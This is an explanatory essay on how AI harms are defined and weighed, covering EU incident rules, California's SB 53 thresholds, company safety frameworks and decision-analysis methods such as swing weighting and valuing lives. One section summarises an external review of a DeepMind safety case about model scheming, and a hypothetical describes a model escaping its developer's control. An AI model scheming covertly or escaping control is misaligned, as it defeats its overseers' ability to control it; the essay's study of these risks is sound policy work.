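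When the European Commission drafted its guidance on serious AI incidents, it expected incident reporting for high-risk systems to start in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). But amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They postpone the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover to August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

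Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and an EU code of practice sets out how they can meet it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, "mental or physical", or for harm to rights, property or the environment.

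### What companies call severe

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies, mostly in their 2025 versions. OpenAI's policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's policy refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

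Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also used the term "catastrophic harm", but Stelling and colleagues don't quote a number of deaths or a dollar amount from it. They finished scoring before Anthropic released a new version in February 2026.

The table compares these thresholds. The last column shows the amount of money divided by the number of people, as in the earlier check on severity scales.

| Threshold | People | Money | Does psychological harm count? | Must it be one incident? | Implied exchange rate |
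|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Not mentioned | Yes | $20 million per person killed or seriously injured |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, excluding share prices | Not mentioned | Yes | $20 million per person killed or seriously injured |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious" harm to property | Yes, if serious (draft guidance) | Yes, but rights infringements must be large-scale | None |
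| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious" harm to property | Yes, if serious | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not mentioned | Not stated | About $100 million per person, if the ranges start at 1,000 people and $100 billion |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Not mentioned | Not stated | $10 million per death |
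| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy also requires a risk to be, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable" before the company tracks it. Depression that deepens over months is not instantaneous, and doctors can often treat it, so it might not qualify even if it affected millions of people.

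### Why "or" need not set a price

The "or" in California's statute means only that either result triggers the same duty, not that the state values a life at $20 million. Similarly, a rule that drivers must report any crash that injures someone or does more than $1,000 of damage does not imply that an injury is worth $1,000. Legislators may choose each figure because it is easy to check, keeps the number of cases manageable, or is one the other side in a negotiation will accept.

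The history of SB 53 supports this reading. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An Assembly analysis of a later draft gives the threshold as more than 50 people, with the dollar figure unchanged. The legislature more likely wanted the law to cover smaller disasters than to double the dollar value of a life, which is what the change would mean if the two figures were equivalent.

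The rate still shows the risk of borrowing a legal threshold for another purpose. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. If a serious injury instead counts as a tenth of a death, 50 serious injuries equal 5 deaths, and the rate becomes $200 million per death. A company that used the statute to choose between safeguards would be treating serious injuries to 51 people as worse than a $900 million loss, a judgment the legislature never made.

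Because the statute joins its two thresholds with "or", it also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that kills 45 people and does $900 million of damage. Neither figure crosses its threshold, so the accident doesn't count as catastrophic. At the rate implied by the statute's thresholds, the deaths are equivalent to another $900 million, for a total of $1.8 billion.

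### What numbers miss, and what words miss

A numerical threshold is useful because people can check whether an accident meets it. A developer, a regulator and a judge who agree on the facts will usually agree on whether an accident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. A company can also work out in advance which scenarios it has to plan for, and the public can see if a legislature or company later weakens the threshold.

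However, a numerical threshold doesn't count harm that falls just below it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but could fall below both of California's thresholds. They also point out that SB 53 has no rule for adding up related incidents. If a model acting alone stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

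Wording such as "serious harm to a person's health" applies whether there is one victim or a thousand, and it can cover kinds of harm that the law's drafters did not foresee. But Gomez and colleagues object that it depends on a measurable level of seriousness, which developers do not have. Two companies could see the same conversation logs and disagree about whether a user's distress amounted to a disease, and the one that reported more cases would look more dangerous.

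A threshold of one death can also miss deaths that show up only in statistics. The Commission's draft guidance counts a harm if it would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident or malfunction. Suppose, as before, that 2,000 of the chatbot's 20 million users in scenario A would have died by suicide anyway, and that the chatbot adds 10 deaths. An investigator who knows only that a victim used the chatbot can put the chance that it caused the death at 10 in 2,010, or about 0.5 percent. On that evidence, the company would report none of the 2,010 deaths, although its product caused 10 of them. Conversation logs might identify some of the 10. The deadlines that act legal lists for general-purpose models also apply when there is a "reasonable suspicion" that the model caused a death, which is an easier standard to meet.

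EU rules for technology failures at banks and other financial firms offer a compromise. As Gomez and colleagues describe them, the rules use several moderate thresholds instead of one or two very large ones. The criteria include whether a failure affects more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. Similar rules for AI could catch the 2,000 thefts, though someone would still have to decide how many distressed users equal 100,000 bank clients without service.

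The wording matters for all three scenarios.

| Scenario | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU definition of a serious incident | OpenAI's 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Companion chatbot: 10 suicides, 2,000 episodes of severe depression | Outside: many separate cases, and none of the three listed kinds of conduct | Inside for any case that someone can link to the chatbot | Probably outside |
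| B. Hospital triage tool: 40 deaths, 400 serious injuries | Outside: a triage error is not one of the listed kinds of conduct | Inside, though different reporting rules apply if the tool is a medical device | Outside |
| C. Biological attack: 100,000 deaths, 300,000 serious illnesses | Inside, if a frontier model gave expert-level help | Inside | Inside |

Scenario B shows that a high number of victims is not always enough to make harm catastrophic under SB 53. The fault kills or seriously injures 440 people, almost nine times California's threshold, but the law would not cover it even if the tool ran on a frontier model. The legislature chose this deliberately because it was concerned with weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control. "Not catastrophic under SB 53" is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

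### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and cited tests as evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

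Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a DeepMind safety case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), reports that the safety case never defined severe harm. A related DeepMind paper described severe harm as harm from "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". That paper excluded ordinary car crashes, included human extinction and left society to decide about everything in between.

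DeepMind had a point, since a company has no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. But Barrett and colleagues reply that, until society agrees, the company still has to state the scale of harm its argument covers, because nobody can check a claim whose main term is undefined. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, all from a single incident. They based this definition on the RAISE Act and on a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, whose "severe" level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths. An appendix instead gives more than 100 deaths, which is better because a range that stops at 1,000 leaves out larger disasters.

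The definition affects the review's own conclusions. To show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents in which ordinary software changes did great damage:

| Accident | Estimated loss | Above $1 billion (the reviewers)? | Above $100 billion (OpenAI, roughly)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024: a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Yes | Not on this estimate |
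| Knight Capital, 2012: faulty trading code sent over four million orders in 45 minutes | More than $460 million | No | No |

The CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample under the reviewers' definition, but the Knight Capital failure is not because it cost less than half of their threshold. DeepMind could also reply that neither accident significantly harmed humanity. The two sides would then disagree about what "severe" means rather than about what Gemini can do.

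The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions. The missing definition is a serious gap by that standard, though it would be more forgivable in an exploratory paper.

### How much risk will a company accept?

A precise definition of severe harm does not specify how likely that harm can be before a company must act. OpenAI's definition does not distinguish between a 1 in 10 chance of killing 5,000 people in a year (500 expected deaths) and a 1 in a million chance (0.005 expected deaths). An organisation's risk tolerance is the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of both severity and probability.

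Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had set one.

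Meta's policy lists outcomes that the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This wording is more specific than "severe harm", though people could still disagree about what counts as widespread.

The scores measure only what companies have published, so a company with careful internal rules and a short public policy would score badly. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of how much detail each policy gives. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy. The finding that no policy states a probability is firmer than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

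Companies have reasons to stay vague. The science of estimating these probabilities is immature, and a published number can become a liability. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, and a broken promise to keep risk "acceptable" is hard to prove. Specific thresholds can also become inconvenient when a model exceeds them. xAI's draft policy set specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 its model Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, released the next month, dropped the thresholds, which outsiders noticed because the draft had been specific.

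In some policies, the acceptable level of risk also depends on what competitors do. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This argument is reasonable for one release, but if ten companies each add 10 expected deaths a year and call the increase small, the total reaches 100 a year without anyone having decided to accept it.

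### Acting before the harm

A company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can count the deaths it might cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies and governments on how to define these thresholds. They do not say how many deaths are intolerable, and most of their advice is about acting early enough.

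They mainly recommend leaving a margin of safety. For weapons, they would set the threshold where a model becomes substantially more useful than existing sources such as technical manuals, well before it can guide someone through an attack. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release.

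The margin should also allow for uncertain measurements. Suppose a company will not release a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more. A trial finds an increase of 8 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. The average is below the threshold but the range extends above it, so Raman and colleagues would have the company run a larger trial before concluding the model is safe.

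They want thresholds to cover small harms that accumulate as well as single disasters, and they recommend graded severity scales with steps such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths. They also warn that the same damage can be manageable in a rich country and catastrophic in a poor one. A loss of $1 billion is 0.1 percent of a $1 trillion economy but 10 percent of a $10 billion one, so a law that copied California's figure could fail to cover a national disaster. A threshold set as a share of national income would avoid this problem and be as easy to test.

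Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. They also say that a threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same evidence to agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Substantially more useful" does not meet that standard without a number, such as the 10 points in the laboratory example.

They do not want companies to choose that number alone, because companies and the public are willing to accept different levels of risk. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A regulator could start by requiring each developer to publish the number of deaths, amount of damage and yearly probability that it treats as its limit.

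## Weighing different kinds of harm against one another

California's law lists deaths and property damage side by side without setting a dollar value on a death. But if a company can afford only one safeguard, and one option would save more lives while another would prevent more depression, it has to decide at least roughly how much depression prevented would make up for a life lost. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, uses the term "value trade-off" for how large a gain on one objective makes up for a given loss on another.

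Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot is choosing among three safeguards. A crisis detector would scan conversations for signs of suicidal planning, session limits would end very long conversations, and local storage would keep conversations on users' phones, where someone who hacks the company couldn't reach them. The table shows the harm the company expects next year under each option.

| Option | Deaths | Episodes of severe depression | People whose conversations leak |
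|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detector | 8 | 1,800 | 50,000 |
| Session limits | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Local storage | 10 | 2,000 | 0 |

### Swing weights

The usual way to combine such columns is an additive value function. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, gives the formula:

overall value = (score on one objective × its weight) + (score on another × its weight) + …

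Each score runs from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best, so ten deaths score 0 and eight score 100. For depression, 2,000 episodes score 0, 1,800 score 20 and 1,000 score 100. The weights add up to 1.

The weights come from a procedure called swing weighting:

1. Imagine an option with the worst result in every column: 10 deaths, 2,000 episodes and 50,000 leaks.
2. Choose the one column you would most like to move from its worst result to its best, and give that swing 100 points.
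3. Rate the other swings against it.
4. Divide each rating by the total.

Suppose the company's team gives 100 points to preventing 1,000 episodes, 40 to preventing 50,000 leaks and 20 to preventing two deaths. Dividing each by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Session limits score 0.625 × 100 = 62.5. The crisis detector scores 0.125 × 100 + 0.625 × 20 = 25, and local storage also scores 25.

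Deaths get the smallest weight here, but that weight covers only the two deaths at stake, not human life in general. Each death is rated at 10 points and each episode at a tenth of a point, so one death counts as much as 100 episodes. A team that thinks 100 is too low should raise its rating for deaths.

Adding scores works only if the trade-off between two harms does not depend on the level of a third. The British guide suggests listening for people who answer "it depends". For example, someone might refuse to weigh leaks against deaths without knowing how many users are depressed, because leaked conversations about depression do more damage. The team could fix this by counting leaks of such conversations separately.

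### Why "importance" weights are meaningless

If the team had ignored the swings and assigned life 70 percent of the weight, mental health 20 and privacy 10, the crisis detector would have won with 74 points, against 20 for session limits and 10 for local storage. With two deaths and 1,000 episodes at stake, these weights make one death equal to 1,750 episodes. If the best option prevented only 0.1 deaths, the same weights would make one death equal to 35,000 episodes, even though the team's views had not changed.

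A 70 percent weight on life therefore has no meaning until someone states how many lives are at stake. The British guide gives the example of safety, which people mistakenly give a huge weight because it sounds important, even when the options hardly differ on it. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts set weights by importance alone. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that the importance weights people stated directly did not change with the range of outcomes, though they should have.

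The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls swing weighting "the critical element" of the method. Fixing the ends of each scale before anyone proposes options also helps. Otherwise, adding one terrible option widens the range, and the team has to set its weights again.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

Expressing harms in money lets governments compare them with the cost of preventing them. To include deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and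 real incomes have risen.

Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and prevents one expected death and $20 million of fraud. If we value preventing the death at $14.2 million, the benefits total $34.2 million and the safeguard is worth buying. An analysis that counted only the fraud would show a $10 million loss.

The value of a statistical life makes sense only for small risks, and it is not a price at which anybody would agree to die. A stronger objection is that people's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have. Using one figure for a whole country stops a poor person's death from counting for less than a rich person's there, but deaths in poorer countries can still count for less than deaths in richer ones. If a developer valued deaths at $14.2 million in the United States and $1 million in a poorer country, it would treat one American death as worse than 14 deaths there.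 A developer whose product has users all over the world therefore needs to value deaths the same in every country.

### Trading people for people

Person trade-off questions compare harms without using money. Like the surveys behind the disability weights, they compare saving a life with preventing cases of another harm. An interviewer varies the number of cases until the respondent cannot choose. Suppose a respondent would save one life rather than prevent 50 six-month episodes of severe depression, would prevent 200 episodes rather than save the life, and cannot decide at 120. This respondent judges an episode to be 1/120 as bad as a death.

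The interviewer should then check the answers against one another. If a respondent equates one death with 10 cases of permanent paralysis, and one case of paralysis with 20 episodes of depression, then one death should equal 200 episodes of depression. If the respondent gives a different number when comparing death and depression directly, at least one of the three answers must be wrong, and the respondent can decide which to revise. Long interviews leave time for such checks, so they are probably better suited to these questions than internet polls.

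### Strict priority for life

Some people refuse to trade lives for anything else. They can use a lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order. They compare deaths first and look at the next harm only if the deaths are equal. Under this rule, the crisis detector would rank first in the chatbot example, with 8 deaths against 10, whatever the other columns contained. The rule is appealing because no company could use it to excuse deaths by pointing to its profits.

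If other harms only break ties in expected deaths, they almost never count, because two options almost never have exactly the same expected deaths. An option with 9.999 expected deaths would rank above one with 10, even if the second prevented a million episodes of depression.

Treating small differences as ties leads to contradictions. Suppose the company ignores any difference of less than one death.

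| Option | Expected deaths | Episodes of depression |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10.0 | 3,000 |
| Y | 10.8 | 2,000 |
| Z | 11.6 | 1,000 |

Y beats X because their death tolls count as tied and Y has less depression. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X has 1.6 fewer deaths, so each option loses to one of the others.

Giving lives strict priority over money can also cause deaths. In a 1997 article, summarised in Duke University's list of his publications, Ralph L. Keeney argued that people who bear the cost of regulation have less to spend on their own health and safety, so more of them die. A safeguard that costs billions and prevents one death might therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. Assessors can avoid much of this problem with a milder rule, rejecting any option above a fixed number of deaths and weighing the rest in the ordinary way.

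### Ranking without weights

An assessor can discard some options without any weights. A warning label that left the chatbot at 10 deaths, 2,000 episodes and 50,000 leaks would be no better than session limits on any of the three harms and worse on depression, so nobody who cares about these harms should choose it. Decision analysts say that session limits dominate the label. None of the three original options is dominated, because each is best on at least one harm.

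If the team agrees only on the order of the swings, a formula can turn the order into weights. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys such formulas, which are used because people struggle to state exact trade-offs. A common one gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to three ranked objectives. With depression first, leaks second and deaths third, these weights make session limits win with 61 points. But the order alone does not settle the choice, because weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 fit the same order and make the crisis detector win by about 40 points to 34.

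Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, use rankings to compare whole categories of AI harm. They start from 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, which record the category of harm and the group that suffered it. Someone then ranks the groups by how severe harm to each would be. The paper draws a curve of these ranks against the cumulative share of annotations and measures the area under it, but a simpler formula gives the same result:

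score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Suppose there are three groups, with workers ranked 1, users 2 and children 3. If 20 percent of the annotations in a category concern workers, 50 percent users and 30 percent children, the average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1, and the score is (2.1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.53.

Vei and colleagues illustrate the method with nine groups, ranked from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scores 0.73, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

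These scores depend on who is harmed but not on how badly, so a user's death ranks the same as a user's bruise. Because the formula uses only shares, the number of incidents doesn't affect the scores either, and a category with 10 victims can score higher than one with 10,000.

Vei and colleagues prefer ranks because nobody has to say how far apart two levels of severity are. But averaging the ranks assumes that the levels are equally far apart. In the example with three groups, a harm that falls entirely on users scores 0.5, and so does one that falls half on workers and half on children. That tie is right only if the difference in severity between harming a worker and harming a user is the same as between harming a user and harming a child.

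The results depend heavily on the ranking of the groups. Vei and colleagues report that physical harm could score from 0.13 to 0.86 under different rankings. When they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, the order of the categories barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This suggests that small disagreements about the ranking matter little, but large ones could still change the results. Their illustrative ranking puts the general public above vulnerable groups, and many people would reverse that.

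### How Switzerland and the Netherlands combine harms

Governments that compare floods with cyberattacks have to combine several kinds of harm, and Switzerland does this by expressing them in money. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) sets a marginal cost for each kind of damage, meaning the value of avoiding one more unit of it. About 270 experts took part in the latest analysis, and the estimates of likelihood and damage came from an expert survey, according to the office's *National risk analysis DES*. The office's *Risk matrix and hazard files* covers 44 hazards and shows the total damage from each scenario in billions of Swiss francs.

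If a death were priced at a hypothetical 5 million francs and an injury at 100,000, a blackout that killed 100 people, injured 2,000 and cost businesses 3 billion francs would total 0.5 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.7 billion francs. Anyone who thinks the price of a death is too low can double it, which raises the total only to 4.2 billion.

In the Dutch methods from 2009 and 2019 that the Swiss methodology cites, assessors rate each kind of impact on five levels, from A to E, and combine the ratings into an overall impact. They don't have to put a price on a loss of territory or of trust in government, but they still need to know how many Ds equal an E. That depends on the spacing of the levels, which implicitly sets the weights. Three Ds equal one E if each level counts three times as much as the one below, but it takes ten if each level counts ten times as much.

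### Does a death count for more when many die together?

All the methods so far treat 100 deaths in one disaster like 100 deaths in separate accidents. An assessor who wants to give disasters extra weight can use the formula

weighted harm = p × N^a

where p is the probability, N is the number of deaths and a is a number the assessor chooses. With a = 1, the result is expected deaths. With a = 2, it is the N² proposal from the earlier debate about accidents that kill many people at once.

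Swiss officials have used such a weight. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *KATARISK Methode*, from a 2003 assessment, describes how they converted expected damage into francs and presented it both with and without "risk aversion" towards disasters. The office set the extra weights at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 for five classes of event. If each class is ten times as large as the one below, these weights correspond to a value of about 1.5 for *a*. An expected loss of 5 million francs a year in the top class would count as 500 million, more than an expected loss of 50 million in the bottom class.

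The case for a = 1 is that each victim loses just as much however many others die on the same day. A higher value can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can prevent either 100 certain, separate deaths or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. With a = 1.5, the disaster counts as 0.001 × 10,000^1.5 = 1,000, and the separate deaths count as 100. The government would prevent the disaster, and on average 90 more people would die than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

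Supporters of a higher value of a reply that disasters do damage that a count of deaths misses. Hospitals overflow, so patients with unrelated illnesses die too, and a town that loses half its people may never recover. This damage is a good reason to worry more about disasters, but an assessor can count most of it directly. Adding the extra deaths to N and also raising a would count them twice. A higher value of a makes most sense when nobody can estimate the wider damage, or when people object to mass death in itself.

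Not everyone shares that last preference. Suppose a crew of 100 must either accept a 1 in 100 chance that all of them die or draw lots to choose one person who will certainly die. Each person's risk of death is 1 in 100 either way. Any a above 1 favours drawing lots, but some crews would rather face the danger together.

Some formulas for AI risk also include extra weight. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to combine likelihood and severity, both rated from 1 to 6 in practice. The table applies each method to two invented risks.

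| Formula | Likelihood 2, severity 6 | Likelihood 5, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood × severity | 12 | 15 |
| Likelihood × severity² | 72 | 45 |

The risks tie under one formula, and the other two formulas rank them in opposite orders. Brayé and colleagues leave the choice of formula to a panel of experts. The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, as with any arithmetic on numbered categories.

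### Can enough headaches outweigh a death?

Suppose a screen update gives 5 million people a headache for four hours. With an illustrative disability weight of 0.05, the loss is 5,000,000 × 0.05 × 4/8,760, or about 114 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The death of one person with 50 years left to live is a loss of 50 DALYs. The headaches therefore count as more than twice as bad as the death, which many people find absurd.

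Philosophers who accept full aggregation think that some number of headaches must outweigh a death, because each headache is bad and does not become less bad when other people have headaches too.

Opponents compare people one at a time. Nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as that of the person who dies, and no one feels all 5 million headaches. But if numbers never mattered, it would be right to save one life rather than prevent a million people from being paralysed, which is even harder to accept.

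Many people therefore prefer a middle position called limited aggregation, which holds that lesser harms can together outweigh a death only if each is serious enough compared with death. On this view, enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. It is hard to say where to draw the line. If 10 cases of paralysis outweigh a death, and 10 lost hands outweigh a case of paralysis, and so on down in small steps, the chain eventually implies that enough headaches outweigh a death. To avoid that conclusion, defenders must say which step fails, even though the harms on either side of it will be nearly alike.

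The philosopher Alastair Norcross attacks the common view from another direction, in an argument that Beckers and colleagues discuss. He compares three events:

- one person dies
- 5 million people have moderate headaches
- 5 million people each run a 1 in a million risk of dying.

Most people think one death is worse than a headache for everyone in a city. They also think one death is less bad than exposing everyone in the city to a 1 in a million risk of death, for example from a poisonous gas, if five people would die on average. But most of us would drive to a shop for headache pills even if the trip carried that same risk, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. If so, the headaches are also worse than the single death, which contradicts the first judgement.

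Beckers and colleagues reply that people judge the two risks differently, treating the danger of driving as zero because it is familiar, while the same probability seems large when it comes from a strange gas. This explains why people hold all three judgements but does not justify them, because five people die on average in both cases. A better reply is that each driver accepts a risk to relieve their own headache, whereas someone who is left to die to spare strangers a headache gets nothing in return.

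An AI risk assessor does not have to resolve this dispute. On the middle view, severe depression is serious enough to count, but a moment of irritation with a chatbot probably is not. Assessors can total the minor harms separately and check whether including them changes the ranking.

### Children, vulnerable people and future generations

In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for a child's life, twice the value for an adult. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A rule that costs $20 million and prevents one child's death would pass a cost-benefit test at $26 million but fail at the adult value of $13 million.

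The commission gave several reasons for the withdrawal. The evidence came from only four surveys, half of them outside the United States, and they asked about illnesses rather than dangerous products. The rule would also halve the value assigned to a person's life when they turned eighteen, and it might give the safety of older people lower priority. The commission also worried about losing in court and about appearing to inflate benefits to justify regulation.

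The evidence does look too thin to support a factor of exactly two. But the surveys measure what people would pay, and some reasons for protecting children don't depend on that. Children cannot judge many dangers for themselves, and they did not choose the products around them. The commission accepts that it can give children priority when it decides which rules to pursue, but it objects to hiding that choice inside the benefit figures. An analyst can meet this objection by publishing the totals with and without the extra weight.

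Assessors should also avoid counting youth twice. In the earlier example, counting life years already gives a ten-year-old's death 11 times the weight of an eighty-year-old's. Doubling the child's value as well would raise that to 22 times.

Beckers and colleagues' penalty for vulnerable groups is a fixed amount that applies when the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. A policy that barely exceeds the margin for teenagers therefore receives the same penalty as one that far exceeds it. A penalty that grew with the gap between the two averages would give companies a reason to keep narrowing that gap.

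Governments mostly ask how much less to count harms to future generations. The UK government's *Forthcoming change*, a notice about transport appraisal, lists a standard discount rate of 3.5 percent a year and a health rate of 1.5 percent for the first 30 years. This means 100 deaths 30 years from now count as 36 deaths today at the standard rate and 64 at the health rate.

In deciding whether to discount deaths, the reasons for the discount rate matter more than its size. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* attributes 2 percentage points of the standard rate to the expectation that people will be richer, so extra money will do them less good. That reason doesn't apply to deaths, because being richer doesn't make dying any less bad. Another percentage point allows for the risk of a catastrophe. Only the remaining half a point reflects pure impatience, for which the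 Treasury cites a plausible range of 0 to 1 percent.

At a discount rate of half a percent, the 100 deaths would count as 86. Even this discount is hard to defend when the victims are different people, because being born later does not make someone's life less valuable. An assessor who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe directly should leave out the percentage point that the discount rate includes for catastrophe, or at least check that it does not cover the same risk.

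### Can rights go on the same scale?

In the chatbot example, the team scored the privacy that local storage gives users on the same scale as lives and depression. Many lawyers would object to this. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

Different kinds of harm are hard to weigh against one another partly because some are hard to measure. Someone whose private conversations leak may fear what strangers will do with the information, or get into the habit of keeping quiet, without being injured or losing income. These effects are hard to observe, but researchers have found ways to measure depression, which is also hard to observe.

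The moral objection, that violations of rights should not be priced and weighed against benefits, is harder to answer. A right limits what others may do to you, and it would not protect you much if they could override it whenever they benefited enough. If we put a price on the harm of secret surveillance, a company could justify watching a million people by making enough money from it.

Courts sometimes put a monetary figure on a breach of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues use this case to argue that rights can be quantified. But compensating someone for a breach does not make the breach lawful, so a company could not lawfully do the same to a million people by setting aside €400 million.

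The exceptions in the AI Act suggest that the law weighs rights against other interests. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be the same in both cases, so the purpose must be what makes it acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a series of court decisions could show how judges rank different interests, though not by how much one outweighs another.

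They make an exception for the recognised core of a right, where the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. This is a form of strict priority, limited to the worst interferences. However, they let a very low probability of harm move a system into a lower risk class. Someone then has to decide how low that probability must be, which brings back a trade-off between the right and everything else.

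### Does every choice set a weight anyway?

Defenders of common scales reply that regulators who refuse to set weights still weigh harms implicitly when they fund one safeguard and not another. Robin Gregory, who studies environmental decisions, argues that trade-offs necessarily arise when people create and compare ways to manage risk, and that reluctance to face them is one reason policies fail.

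A dispute over a US Environmental Protection Agency decision tests this reply. In January 2026 the agency stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026), saying the estimates were too uncertain. Its head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). But Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that the change amounted to valuing those lives at zero.

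Viscusi is right about the dollar total, because a benefit without a dollar value adds nothing to it. Officials can still consider the number of lives saved alongside the total, and GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) notes that the EPA already does this in some rules on other pollutants. Their decision then sets a limit on the value they place on preventing a death, even if they never write one down. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and prevents 100 deaths. Rejecting it purely because of the cost implies a value of less than $5 million per death prevented, while adopting it purely to save those lives implies a value of at least $5 million.

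The same reasoning applies to rights, up to a point. Suppose a regulator stops the unlawful surveillance of 10,000 people rather than prevent 5 deaths, but in another case prevents 5 deaths rather than stop the unlawful surveillance of 4,000 people. If it cares only about the amount of each harm, it must consider one death as bad as the unlawful surveillance of between 800 and 2,000 people.

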